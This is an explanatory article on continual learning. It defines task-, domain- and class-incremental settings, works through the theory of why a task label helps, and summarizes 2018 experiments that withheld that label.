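# Task-, Domain- and Class-Incremental Learning, and the Effect of Telling a Model Which Task It Faces

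## The three settings and what the model knows in each

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrives in sequence and changes over time, with little or no access to earlier data. In most machine learning, an engineer instead collects the whole dataset, shuffles it and trains on the mixture. This becomes expensive when new data keeps coming. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies still tend to retrain the entire network from scratch at intervals, because a quick update on the new data alone does not work.

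The model fails because of catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Suppose a small network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and then trains only on 2s and 3s. The second round of training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on 2s and 3s, and nothing keeps them at values that work for 0s and 1s. The network soon confuses 0s and 1s. If the same network trains on all four digits mixed together, it learns both distinctions, so a lack of capacity is not the cause. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that they do not. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less.

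Researchers test a continual learner on everything it has learned so far, in three standard settings. The settings differ in whether the model is told at test time which part of the training sequence an input came from. This information changes the problem the model has to solve, so a score in one setting is a poor predictor of performance in another.

### Tasks, task identity and oracles

A task is one segment of the training sequence. In the example above, the 0s and 1s make up the first task and the 2s and 3s the second. *A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) describes a task as an isolated training phase with a new batch of data, which may bring new classes, a new domain or a different kind of output. Other papers call a task a context, an episode or a session.

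Task identity is the label, usually a number, for the task an input belongs to. It is generally available in training because the researcher divided the data into tasks. At test time, someone or something has to attach it to each input. A task-identity oracle is any part of an evaluation that does this and is always right. It may be a number given to the network with the image, or a line in the scoring script that discards every output except those for the correct task. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) points to the limiting case, in which each task has a single class and the task number is therefore the answer.

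Sometimes the task label is part of the request. *Continuum* (Douillard and Lesort, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has learned to walk and to jump and needs to be told which one its operator wants.

### Two questions, three settings

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, separate the settings with two questions. Does the model know the task identity at test time? If it does not, must it work the identity out?

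In task-incremental learning, the model knows which task it faces. It may be given a task number, or the tasks' inputs may differ so plainly that it cannot confuse them. For example, someone who learns the piano and then the violin can see which instrument they are playing.

In domain-incremental learning, the model does not know which task it faces and does not need to. All the tasks share the same possible answers, and only the inputs change. For example, a driving system may meet sun, then rain, then snow. It has to steer properly in each but does not have to identify the weather.

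In class-incremental learning, the model is not told which task an input belongs to and must work it out. Each task brings new classes, and the model must choose among all the classes it has seen so far. A model that has learned cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, must tell a cat from a cow, although it never trained on the two together. This requires both within-task prediction, which is choosing the right class when the task is known (cat or dog), and task prediction, which is working out from the input which task it belongs to (the first pair of animals or the second).

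The same definitions have a compact mathematical form. Each example has three parts: an input x, drawn from the set X of possible inputs; a label y, drawn from the set Y of answers available within a task; and a task label c, drawn from the set C of tasks. The model has to learn a function f, and the settings differ in where C appears:

- Task-incremental: f : X × C → Y
- Domain-incremental: f : X → Y
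- Class-incremental: f : X → C × Y

The sign × forms pairs, so X × C means "an input together with its task label". The task label is therefore given to the model in the first line, absent from the second, and part of the output in the third. A class-incremental network usually maps the input directly to a single list of classes, which van de Ven and colleagues call the global label space G, rather than outputting a separate task label. The class determines the task, so a model that outputs "cow" has also placed the image in the second task.

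### One image of a "2"

The standard toy problem is Split MNIST. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides them into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. The network trains on these tasks one after another. Here X is the set of all 28-by-28-pixel images, C has five members, and Y has two, "first of the pair" and "second of the pair". C × Y therefore has ten members, one for each digit.

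Suppose training is over and the test image shows a 2.

| Setting | What the model receives | What it must decide | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The image and the label "task 2" | Is it a 2 or a 3? | 50% |
| Domain-incremental | The image | Is it even or odd? | 50% |
| Class-incremental | The image | Which of the ten digits is it? | 10% |

The problems in the first two rows have the same chance level but are quite different. In the task-incremental version, the network only ever has to choose between the two digits of one pair, such as 2 and 3. In the domain-incremental version, it has to give the same answer for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which have little in common visually and appeared in five separate rounds of training. (The two categories are even and odd only because the pairs here follow numerical order. In their own experiments, van de Ven and colleagues paired the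 digits at random, so the two groups were arbitrary.) Whether two images belong to the same class therefore depends on the setting. A 0 and a 2 share a class in the second row but not in the third.

Class-incremental learning requires a model to distinguish between classes it learned in different tasks. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) describes a network that first learns to tell 1s from 2s and later 7s from 8s. Both tasks are easy, but a class-incremental learner, unlike a task-incremental one, must also separate 1s from 7s, which look alike in many people's handwriting and never appeared in the same batch.

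The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* illustrates the three settings with a first task containing cats and chickens and a second containing dogs and ducks. In the task-incremental setting, the model chooses between cat and chicken for an image from the first task, and between dog and duck for an image from the second. In the class-incremental setting, it chooses among all four animals. In the domain-incremental setting, which can look contrived in Split MNIST, it decides whether the animal is a mammal or a bird.

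### The dataset does not fix the setting

A second protocol, Permuted MNIST, includes all ten digits in every task. For each task, the researcher draws one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applies it to every image. The images look like noise to a person, but the network can learn them because the rearrangement stays the same throughout the task. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2018) used a sequence of ten such tasks.

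Permuted MNIST fits domain-incremental learning most naturally, because the network has to name a scrambled digit without knowing which scrambling produced it. If the network is also told which scrambling was used, the experiment becomes task-incremental, with the same ten possible answers. If it has to identify both the digit and the scrambling, the experiment becomes class-incremental, with a hundred possible answers and a chance level of 1 percent. Published papers have used Permuted MNIST in all three ways, so a reader who learns only that a method reached 95 percent on it does not know which of these problems the method was tested on.

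### Output heads

Many papers distinguish the settings by network architecture. A classification network ends in a layer of output units, each of which produces a score for one possible answer. A multi-headed network has a separate set of output units for each task, while a single-headed network has one set that all tasks share.

To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, here over the units that are currently active:

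p(o | x) = exp(z_o) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_o is the score of answer o for input x, and the sum runs over the active units j. Inactive units get probability zero. With a multi-headed output, the task label decides which units are active. For example, a network shown an image of a 2 might give "7" the highest score, "2" the next highest and "3" a low one. It answers "2" correctly if only the units for task 2 are active, but with the same scores it answers "7" if all ten units are active.

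The number of heads is related to the three settings, and Chaudhry and colleagues in effect treated them as one distinction. They defined multi-head evaluation as giving the model the task identifier at test time, and single-head evaluation as withholding it. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) gives two reasons to separate the number of heads from the setting. First, separate heads are only one way of using a task label. A network with a single shared head can instead use the label to switch off a different random set of hidden units for each task, a technique called context-dependent gating, and the setting is still task-incremental. Second, "single-headed" covers two different problems. On Split MNIST, a domain-incremental network has one head with two units, and a class-incremental network has one head with ten.

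The three settings differ in their test conditions, whereas the number of heads is part of the network's design. Knowing that an output layer is single-headed is therefore not enough to identify the setting. The reader also has to find out what the output units stand for and whether the network receives the task label anywhere else.

### Where the names come from

The vocabulary settled between 2018 and 2022. In their 2018 paper, van de Ven and Tolias set out the three names, abbreviated Task-IL, Domain-IL and Class-IL. They had noticed that researchers often did not state whether the model received the task label, and that one method that relied on the label had been reported as a large improvement over methods that worked without it. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, independently arrived at a matching scheme, which they called incremental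 task, domain and class learning. They started from how the data differ between tasks. In the domain case only the distribution of inputs changes, in the class case the distribution of labels changes as well, and in the task case each task has a separate set of outputs, so the model needs a task label to select the right set.

The 2019 report by van de Ven and Tolias treated the scheme at length but limited it to training sequences with clear breaks between tasks. The 2022 article dropped that limit. It defines the settings by the mappings above, so tasks can change abruptly or gradually. The names are still used. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, still organize their software library around what the model can access at inference, and they focus on the class-incremental setting because, they argue, a guaranteed task label is often impractical.

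Real problems may combine the settings. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) gives the example of chest imaging during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a new diagnosis appeared while scanning protocols and patient populations were also shifting. This problem is both class-incremental and domain-incremental, and a deployed model is not told which kind of change has occurred.

### Knowing the task in training

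All three definitions concern the test. What the model knows during training is a separate matter, and papers often blur the two.

A task boundary is the point in the training sequence where one task ends and the next begins. Many methods that never see a task label at test time still need to know where the boundaries fall. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, must stop after each task to estimate which weights mattered and store a copy of them, which Hsu and colleagues consider a practical drawback. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) treats knowing the boundaries during training as logically equivalent to knowing the task identities, provided no task repeats, because a method that detects each boundary can number the tasks by counting boundaries.

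*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan et al., 2020) introduced a notation for whether the model is given the task identity. The first letter refers to training and the second to testing, with G for given and N for not given. A final s means the tasks share labels, and a final u means they do not.

- GG is task-incremental learning.
- GNu is class-incremental learning.
- GNs is domain-incremental learning with task labels in training.
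- NNs is domain-incremental learning without them.

There is no NNu setting, in which tasks would have different labels and the model would never be told which task it faces. An unfamiliar label in the training data would already reveal that a new task had started.

By the 2022 definitions, GNs and NNs are the same setting because they don't differ at the test. This is why van de Ven and colleagues advise anyone who runs a domain-incremental experiment to state what the model knew in training. *Clustering-based Domain-Incremental Learning* (2023) departs from this usage by defining the domain-incremental setting as one where the model also doesn't know the task during training. The term "task-based" causes similar confusion. It means only that the training data comes in distinct blocks, so class-incremental experiments are usually task-based too. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual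 Learning* (2026) uses task identifiers to compute the training loss but withholds them at the test.

### Four families of method

Methods with task-specific components give each task its own part of the network, such as a head or a subset of hidden units. At the extreme, each task has a complete network, so no task can overwrite another. These methods use the task label to select the right part, so on their own they work only in the task-incremental setting. In the other settings, they also need a procedure that predicts the task.

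Parameter regularization lets every task train the whole network but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. EWC adds a penalty proportional to Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)² to the current task's loss. Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ_i* is its value at the end of the previous task, and F_i is an estimate of its importance to past tasks. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates importance during training. Functional regularization instead penalizes changes in the network's outputs. Its best-known example is learning without forgetting (LwF).

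Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training data for a new one. The examples may be real data kept in a small store, or imitations generated by a second model. Either way, the network trains on old and new classes together, which approximates training on shuffled data from all the tasks and so reduces forgetting.

Template-based classification learns a separate description of each class, such as the average of its examples in a feature space, and assigns a new input to the class whose description fits best. Training never has to compare two classes, because the comparison happens at test time. The iCaRL method combines this idea with replay of stored examples.

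### How the scores work

The usual measure is final average accuracy. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on the test images of task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k. With T tasks in all, the final average accuracy is

A_T = (1/T) Σ_j a(T, j), with j running from 1 to T.

The formula is the same in every setting, but a(T, j) depends on whether the network is given the task label. Chaudhry and colleagues explain that the network selects from only the classes of task j with the label, and from the classes of all tasks without it.

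Some class-incremental papers instead report average incremental accuracy, the mean of A_1 through A_T. The early terms cover fewer classes, so this average is usually higher than the final accuracy, and the two should not be listed in the same column of a results table. Neither average shows which tasks the errors come from. With two tasks, a network that completely forgot the first and mastered the second has the same final accuracy, 50 percent, as one that mastered the first and never learned the second. Backward transfer helps to tell such cases apart. It is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when the network learned each one to the end of training.

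Researchers usually report scores alongside two reference points. The lower one is fine-tuning, which trains the network on the tasks in sequence with no protection against forgetting. The upper one is joint training, in which the same network learns from the data of all tasks at once. Researchers treat joint training as an approximate ceiling, though a sequential method occasionally scores slightly higher.

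The lower reference point also depends on the setting. Suppose a network trained on Split MNIST has forgotten everything except the last pair of digits, 8 and 9. With the task label, it gets the last task right and guesses between two digits on each of the other four, for an average accuracy of (100 + 4 × 50) / 5, or 60 percent. Without the label, in the class-incremental setting, the same network classifies every image as an 8 or a 9, so it gets the other four tasks entirely wrong and averages 20 percent.

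## Theory: what a task label is worth

Giving a forgetful network the task label can triple its score on Split MNIST without changing its weights. Probability theory explains exactly what the label adds. In class-incremental learning, a correct answer must identify both the task and the class within it, and the label supplies the task.

### A product of two probabilities

Take a model that has learned cats and dogs as its first task and cows and horses as its second, and show it a cat. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, start from the probability that such a model gives to the right class. By the ordinary rules of probability, it is a sum over tasks:

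P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

Here P(c | x) is the probability the model gives to task c, and P(y | x, c) is the probability it gives to class y if the task is c. "Cat" belongs only to the first task, so its probability within any other task is zero. One term of the sum survives:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, c*) P(c* | x)

where c* is the task that contains y. The two factors are within-task prediction and task prediction. If the model is 95 percent sure of "cat" over "dog" but gives the first task only 50 percent, then "cat" gets 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

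Cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

H_CIL(x) = H_WP(x) + H_TP(x)

The subscripts stand for class-incremental learning, within-task prediction and task prediction. In the example, 0.744 = 0.051 + 0.693. The task label sets P(c* | x) to 1, which removes the second term, so it reduces the total loss by exactly the model's task-prediction loss. Here that is 0.693, or one bit, which is 93 percent of the total. Supplying the label would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.475 to 0.95, whereas distinguishing cat from dog perfectly would raise it only to 0.5.

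The value of the label depends on the model. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five tasks, the label reduces its log loss by ln 5, or about 1.61. If a model gives the right task a probability of 0.001, as a network might after forgetting that task's classes, the label reduces its log loss by about 6.9.

Two of the theorems follow almost immediately because neither loss can be negative. Theorem 1 gives a sufficient condition: if H_WP(x) ≤ ε and H_TP(x) ≤ δ, then H_CIL(x) ≤ ε + δ. Theorem 4 gives a necessary condition: if H_CIL(x) ≤ η, then there is a within-task predictor and a task predictor, each with loss at most η. A good class-incremental model must therefore be good at both kinds of prediction, even if it has no built-in task predictor. For example, if a network has ten digit outputs and no task output, adding up the probabilities of each task's digits gives its task prediction.

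### How much the product assumes

Kim and colleagues assume that tasks share no classes and no inputs, but the product holds under a weaker assumption. *PrePrompt* (2025) derives the product in two lines from Bayes' theorem for a system that picks a task-specific prompt, a small set of learned vectors that steers a frozen pretrained model. The proof uses only the fact that the class determines the prompt. The formula therefore still holds for a scrawl that could be either a 1 or a 7, even if the two digits belong to different tasks.

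A class can appear in more than one dataset. If one dataset contains dogs, cats and tigers, and the next contains dogs, computers and cars, Kim and colleagues assign "dog" to the first task and treat the later dogs as further training data for it. When each task has only one class, within-task prediction is always right, so all of the loss is task-prediction loss.

The theorems concern cross-entropy, whereas papers mostly report accuracy, as Kim and colleagues do in their experiments. The same cross-entropy can accompany a right or a wrong prediction. Suppose the correct class, "cat", has its 0.475 and the second task has the other half of the probability. If the model assigns 98 percent of that half to "cow", then "cow" gets 0.49 and the model predicts it instead of "cat". If several other tasks share that half evenly, the model predicts "cat". The loss is 0.744 in both cases, so multiplying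 within-task accuracy by task accuracy does not reliably give class-incremental accuracy.

One inequality does carry over to accuracy. On the same outputs, task-incremental accuracy is always at least as high as class-incremental accuracy. If the right class has the highest score of all the classes, it also has the highest score within its own task, so restricting the outputs to the correct task can fix a wrong answer but can't make a right answer wrong.

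### Recognizing the task by rejecting the others

Theorem 2 connects task prediction to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike the data a model trained on. Each task k has a detector that outputs P'_k(x), the probability that x belongs to that task, and H_OOD,k is the detector's loss on this yes-or-no question.

The first half of the theorem turns a task predictor into detectors. If H_TP(x) ≤ δ, then using P(k | x) as the detector for task k gives every detector a loss of at most δ. The second half builds a task predictor out of detectors by dividing each one's output by the sum of them all. If the detector losses are at most δ_k, then

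H_TP(x) ≤ e^(δ_c*) Σ_k (1 − e^(−δ_k))

The right-hand side goes to zero as the detectors become perfect. Theorem 3 adds the within-task loss, so H_CIL(x) is at most ε plus the same expression. Theorem 4 gives a converse, that a class-incremental loss of at most η implies that each task has a detector with a loss of at most η.

The sum over k matters in practice because it grows with the number of tasks. Suppose the right task's detector outputs 0.95 and each of the others outputs 0.05. With two tasks, the right one gets a probability of 0.95. With five, it gets 0.95 / (0.95 + 4 × 0.05), or 0.83, with twenty 0.5, and with a hundred 0.16. Detectors that are good enough for a short sequence of tasks may therefore be far too weak for a long one.

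"Out of distribution" also has two meanings here, which *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates. A cow is outside the cat-and-dog task but belongs to a second task the system has learned, so rejecting it from the first task helps to place it in the second. A bicycle belongs to neither task. Because the formula divides by the sum of the detectors' outputs, it will still distribute the bicycle's probability among the known tasks.

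*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary detectors are the wrong tool for predicting the task. Such a detector measures how typical an input is of one task, but the useful measure is how much more typical it is of that task than of the rest. In the paper's counterexample, inputs follow bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for one task and 0.1 for all the others. The value 0 is the most typical input of the first task, yet it is ten times as likely to come from the others. The value 1 is less typical of the first task but almost impossible for the others. A detector trained only on the first task's data therefore ranks 0 above 1, although 1 is more likely to belong to that task.

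The remedy is the likelihood ratio p_c(x) / p_rest(x), the density of the input under the task divided by its density under all the other tasks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio rejects the most inputs from other tasks for any given rate of wrongly rejecting the task's own. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which requires detectors that do well on the other tasks' inputs but doesn't explain how to get them. Lin and colleagues estimate p_rest from stored examples of other tasks, so their remedy needs some access to old data.

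### Heads with no common scale

A model can forget nothing within its tasks and still fail as soon as the label is gone. The simplest reason lies in the softmax function. If one head's outputs all rise by a constant a, the constant cancels:

exp(z_o + a) / Σ_j exp(z_j + a) = exp(z_o) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The head's probabilities, its training loss and its accuracy on its own task stay exactly as they were. But the raw scores have moved relative to those of every other head. Here are some invented scores for the picture of a cat:

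| | Cat (head 1) | Dog (head 1) | Cow (head 2) | Horse (head 2) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cat |
| After adding 5 to head 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Cow |

In both rows, head 1 gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 against "dog", and head 2 gives "cow" a probability of 0.73 against "horse", so a task-incremental test gives the same result for both rows. But a softmax over all four scores gives the first task a probability of 0.85 in the top row and 0.04 in the bottom one. If each head trains only on its own task with its own softmax, its loss is the same for every value of the constant, so the loss does not favour the top row.

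Detectors can have the same problem. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect detection for each task can lead to wrong classes, because the sizes of the outputs differ between tasks. Suppose the first task's detector outputs 0.6 for its own images and 0.1 for all others, while the second task's outputs 0.9 for its own and 0.7 for all others. With a suitable threshold, each detector separates its own images from the rest perfectly. But a cat from the first task scores 0.6 on the first detector and 0.7 on the second, so it is assigned to the wrong task. Theorem 2 still holds because it requires a low cross-entropy loss, and a detector that gives a cat a 70 percent chance of being a cow or a horse has a high one. Many papers measure detectors by how well they rank inputs, but even a perfect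 ranking does not guarantee the low loss that the theorem requires.

Unequal offsets and scales are easy to correct, but doing so has not solved the problem. Kim and colleagues rescale each head's output as α_k f(x)_k + β_k, fitting α_k and β_k on a few stored examples, and report some improvement. Lin and colleagues found that calibrating their task models made little difference. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*. They adapted a pretrained network to each task with small weight updates and trained each head only on its own task's classes. Supplying the task identity to the finished model corrected about 80 percent of its errors, so most of the within-task ability was intact. They then standardized each head's top score, using its mean and spread on the head's own training data, which changed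 accuracy on the five datasets by between −0.79 and +0.35 percentage points.

A constant offset is enough to prove that a model can fail without forgetting, but it explains little of the failure in that experiment. Xu and colleagues found that heads respond to other tasks' inputs through feature directions that inputs from their own task rarely use. The resulting error varies from input to input, so a constant correction to each head cannot remove it.

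### Classes that never meet in training

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, trace the difficulty to the order of training. To classify a cat correctly, the model must score "cat" higher than "cow". But the weights for "cow" do not exist during the first task, and examples of cats are no longer available during the second, so training can never check or enforce this. The model may also lack the features it needs to tell the classes apart. If the first task is to tell white cats from black cats, and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs, colour is enough for both, and the model has no reason to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

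Their numerical example is small enough to check by hand. The first task has two inputs, (−1, 1) of class 0 and (1, 1) of class 1. A linear classifier learns the weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) for these classes, and then freezes them. The second task has the inputs (0, −2) of class 2 and (−3, −2) of class 3, for which it learns the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Multiplying inputs by weights gives these scores:

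| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | With task label | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0, right | 3, wrong |
| (1, 1), class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1, right | 2, wrong |
| (0, −2), class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 2, right | 0 or 1, wrong |
| (−3, −2), class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 3, right | 0, wrong |

Lesort and colleagues highlight the first row, but without the task label the classifier gets all four rows wrong, even though the old weights did not change. With the label, it scores 100 percent. Calibrating the heads cannot fix the errors. The first row requires lower scores from the second head and the last row requires higher ones, and no positive scale and offset for each head can satisfy both.

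This is a stronger objection to parameter regularization than forgetting would be, because methods such as EWC are designed to keep old weights in place, and here the problem remains even though those weights don't change at all. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that class-incremental learning may unavoidably require either replay or template-based classification, because both provide a way to compare such classes. Kim and colleagues use their own theorem to explain that replay helps because stored examples of old tasks serve as out-of-distribution data for the new one. However, the stored sets are small, and the model trains on the earliest tasks before any later data exists.

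*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, February 2026), a theoretical paper, disputes that replay or templates are necessary. It analyses a network with one head shared by all classes, where the failure takes a different form. When the network trains on an image of a cow, the shared softmax raises the score for "cow" and lowers the scores for "cat" and "dog", and there are no cat or dog images to counteract this. The update contains a useful part and an interfering part, and the interfering part varies from image to image. EWC's penalty depends only on the current weights, so its correction is the same for every image and can at best offset the average interference.

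If this is right, a better estimate of which weights matter should not help. The researchers tested this on two tasks of Split MNIST, with a network small enough that they could calculate the full matrix of weight importances that EWC approximates. Even with the full matrix, the class-incremental loss fell at first and then rose again.

Their alternative, Equilibrium Fisher Control, applies the protection to the network's activity on each image, before the weights change. According to their Theorem 3.2, each update lowers the class-incremental loss, apart from an error term that is small when old-task directions are strongly protected. On the full Split MNIST sequence, the method reached 51.4 percent accuracy without stored examples, against about 20 percent for EWC and its relatives. A replay method with 200 stored examples reached 71.1 percent, and joint training reached 98.2 percent. A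 network can evidently learn something about the boundary between old and new classes without seeing them together. However, the theorem does not bound the final loss, and the method closed less than half of the accuracy gap between EWC and joint training.

### When a wrong guess at the domain is harmless

In domain-incremental learning, every task shares the same answers, so the sum over tasks no longer shrinks to one term:

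P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

Without a task label, the model's answer is an average of the answers it would give in each domain, weighted by the probability it assigns to each domain. Suppose a model has learned from British and then French street photographs, and receives a British picture of a car driving on the left. If the question is whether the picture contains a car, the model would answer yes with a probability of 0.9 in either domain, so the average is 0.9 even if it gets the country wrong. If the question is whether the car is on the correct side of the road, the model might answer yes with a probability of 0.9 for Britain and 0.1 for France. When it assigns the two countries equal probability, the average is 0.5, and the label would raise it to 0.9.

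Theories of domain-incremental learning allow two domains to give the same input either the same label or different labels. *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023), for example, gives each domain i its own labelling function f_i.

Even when the true answers agree across domains, putting weight on the wrong domain can do harm, because the average uses the model's learned answers. On Split MNIST with even and odd digits, for example, a 2 is even in every domain, but what the network learned from 0s and 1s may be useless for a 2 and may well lead it to classify the 2 as odd.

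*Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorems of Kim and colleagues to this setting and to pretrained models. For domain-incremental learning with t domains, it bounds the loss of the averaged prediction by δ + ε + log t, compared with δ + ε for class-incremental learning. The domain-incremental bound is higher, even though the model has less to work out, because it allows for inputs that could belong to several domains. The derivation shows that the log t term vanishes for an input that belongs to only one. For such an input, the sum over domains includes the correct domain's term, and the other terms can only add to it, so a model's domain-incremental loss never exceeds its loss for naming both the answer and the domain.

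### Information in the label and help for the learner

A label's value to a particular model is a poor measure of how much information the label contains. When the input determines the task, an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities, would give the right task a probability of 1. Its task-prediction loss would be zero, and the label would not help it. In general, the label is worth I(Y; C | X) to such a classifier, which is the average amount by which knowing the task reduces its uncertainty about the answer once it has seen the input. In class-incremental learning, where the answer determines the task, this equals H(C | X), the average uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the input. Where tasks share answers, it can be smaller. For example, if each task is a country and a street photograph plainly contains a car, knowing the country doesn't make the classifier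 more certain of the answer "car", even if the photograph leaves the country uncertain.

If tasks share no inputs, as Kim and colleagues assume, H(C | X) is zero, and all of the task-prediction loss in their theorems is due to the model's error. Split MNIST comes close to this case, because anyone who recognizes a 2 and knows how the digits were split also knows that it came from the second task. On such data, a task label makes up for the network's failure to learn to identify the task from the image.

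For other problems, the label supplies information that the input lacks. Under Kim and colleagues' definition of task-incremental learning, one task can be to identify a dog's breed and another to identify the kind of animal in a picture. A photograph of a labrador fits both tasks, and no classifier could tell from the photograph alone which answer is wanted, so the question is incomplete without the label. The car on the left side of the road is an intermediate case, since a road sign in the background may or may not reveal the country.

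### From a finished model to a way of training

The theorems describe a trained model, regardless of how it was trained. Kim and colleagues write that their theory identifies what designers should achieve but "gives no guidance on how to do it". They recommend combining a method that prevents forgetting within tasks with a strong out-of-distribution detector. Support for this advice comes more from their experiments, in which such combinations raised class-incremental accuracy, than from the proofs.

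It is also risky to treat the two factors as independent. Better within-task prediction lowers the total loss if task prediction stays the same, but a change to a shared network usually affects both. Wang, Xie and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the features of new classes away from those of old ones. They tested it on Split CIFAR-100, which divides a hundred classes of small photographs into ten tasks. As they strengthened the penalty, a version of the system with only the within-task component fell from 75.1 to 71.5 percent, while the complete system rose from about 90 to 93 percent.

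They also found that a system can choose the wrong task-specific component and still predict the right class. One prompt-based method identified fewer than 40 percent of tasks correctly but still reached considerable classification accuracy, because a single output layer covered all the classes and could often correct for the wrong prompt. A version with a separate head for each task did much worse, since every wrong choice of task also ruled out the right class. Class-incremental accuracy can therefore exceed the accuracy of a built-in task selector. In the theorems, P(c | x) is the task prediction implied by the final answer, which may be better than the selector's.

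Recent designs still start from the product. *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) replaces task identity with module identity, meaning which of several small add-on networks should handle the input. It identifies two practical obstacles that the formula does not address. Repeatedly updating or merging the modules worsens within-task prediction, and how well pretrained features can be used to choose a module depends on how closely the pretraining data resembles the new data.

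## Early experiments that withheld the task label

The version of Split MNIST that made parameter regularization look successful gave the model the task label. Zenke and colleagues introduced it in 2017 to test synaptic intelligence, and most papers that adopted it over the next year kept the label. In *Variational Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017) tried EWC with and without a separate head for each task. EWC worked better with separate heads, so they used that version as the baseline for their own method, which also had separate heads. This was fair to EWC, but it meant that every method in the comparison had the label.

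In 2018, two papers from the University of Oxford objected to this practice and tested what happened without the label.

### The same methods with and without the label

Chaudhry and colleagues argued that the label is an extra supervisory signal, and that a test without it is closer to practical use. They ran each method both ways on Split MNIST, with a network of two hidden layers, and on Split CIFAR-100, with a small convolutional network. Some of the runs without the label also used stored examples from earlier tasks, 10 per class for MNIST and 25 per class for CIFAR-100. These are the final average accuracies, in percent:

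| Method | MNIST, with label | MNIST, without | CIFAR-100, with label | CIFAR-100, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90.3 | 38.0 | 44.4 | 10.2 |
| EWC (a faster variant) | 99.3 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 23.1 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.3 | 57.6 | 73.2 | 22.8 |
| No protection, stored examples | – | 73.7 | – | 12.9 |
| EWC, stored examples | – | 79.7 | – | 33.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence, stored examples | – | 78.7 | – | 33.6 |

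The regularization methods are almost perfect on MNIST when they are given the task label, and Chaudhry and colleagues remark that such results make the problem look solved. When the label is withheld, the accuracy of synaptic intelligence drops by about 42 percentage points on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-100.

Forgetting explains surprisingly little of this drop. Chaudhry and colleagues measured forgetting as the fall from a task's best earlier accuracy to its current accuracy, averaged over the earlier tasks. For EWC on MNIST without the label, it was only 0.08. They also introduced a measure of the failure to learn new tasks, which they called intransigence:

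I_k = a*_k − a(k, k)

Here a(k, k) is the network's accuracy on task k just after training on it, and a*_k is the accuracy on that task of a reference network trained on all the data so far. On the fifth task, EWC's intransigence was 0.01 with the label and 0.77 without it. Since a*_k cannot exceed 1, EWC without the label classified at most 23 percent of 8s and 9s correctly just after training on them. Even the unprotected network, which was trained without a penalty, classified at most 71 percent of them correctly.

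Chaudhry and colleagues attribute intransigence to the lack of old classes to compare with the new ones. Storing ten images per old class to allow this comparison reduced the intransigence of synaptic intelligence from 0.8 to 0.05, but its forgetting rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

On MNIST, those few images raised the unprotected network's accuracy from 38.0 to 73.7 percent, whereas the better of the two penalties raised it only to 57.6. On CIFAR-100, stored examples helped little by themselves, and the best results came from combining them with a penalty. The unprotected network needed about 200 stored images per class, 40 percent of the data, to match the regularized ones. Chaudhry and colleagues' method, RWalk, combines two kinds of penalty with stored examples. It was the most accurate method without the label, at 82.5 percent on MNIST, but with the label it tied with EWC and synaptic intelligence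 at 99.3.

### Why a known task might not need continual learning

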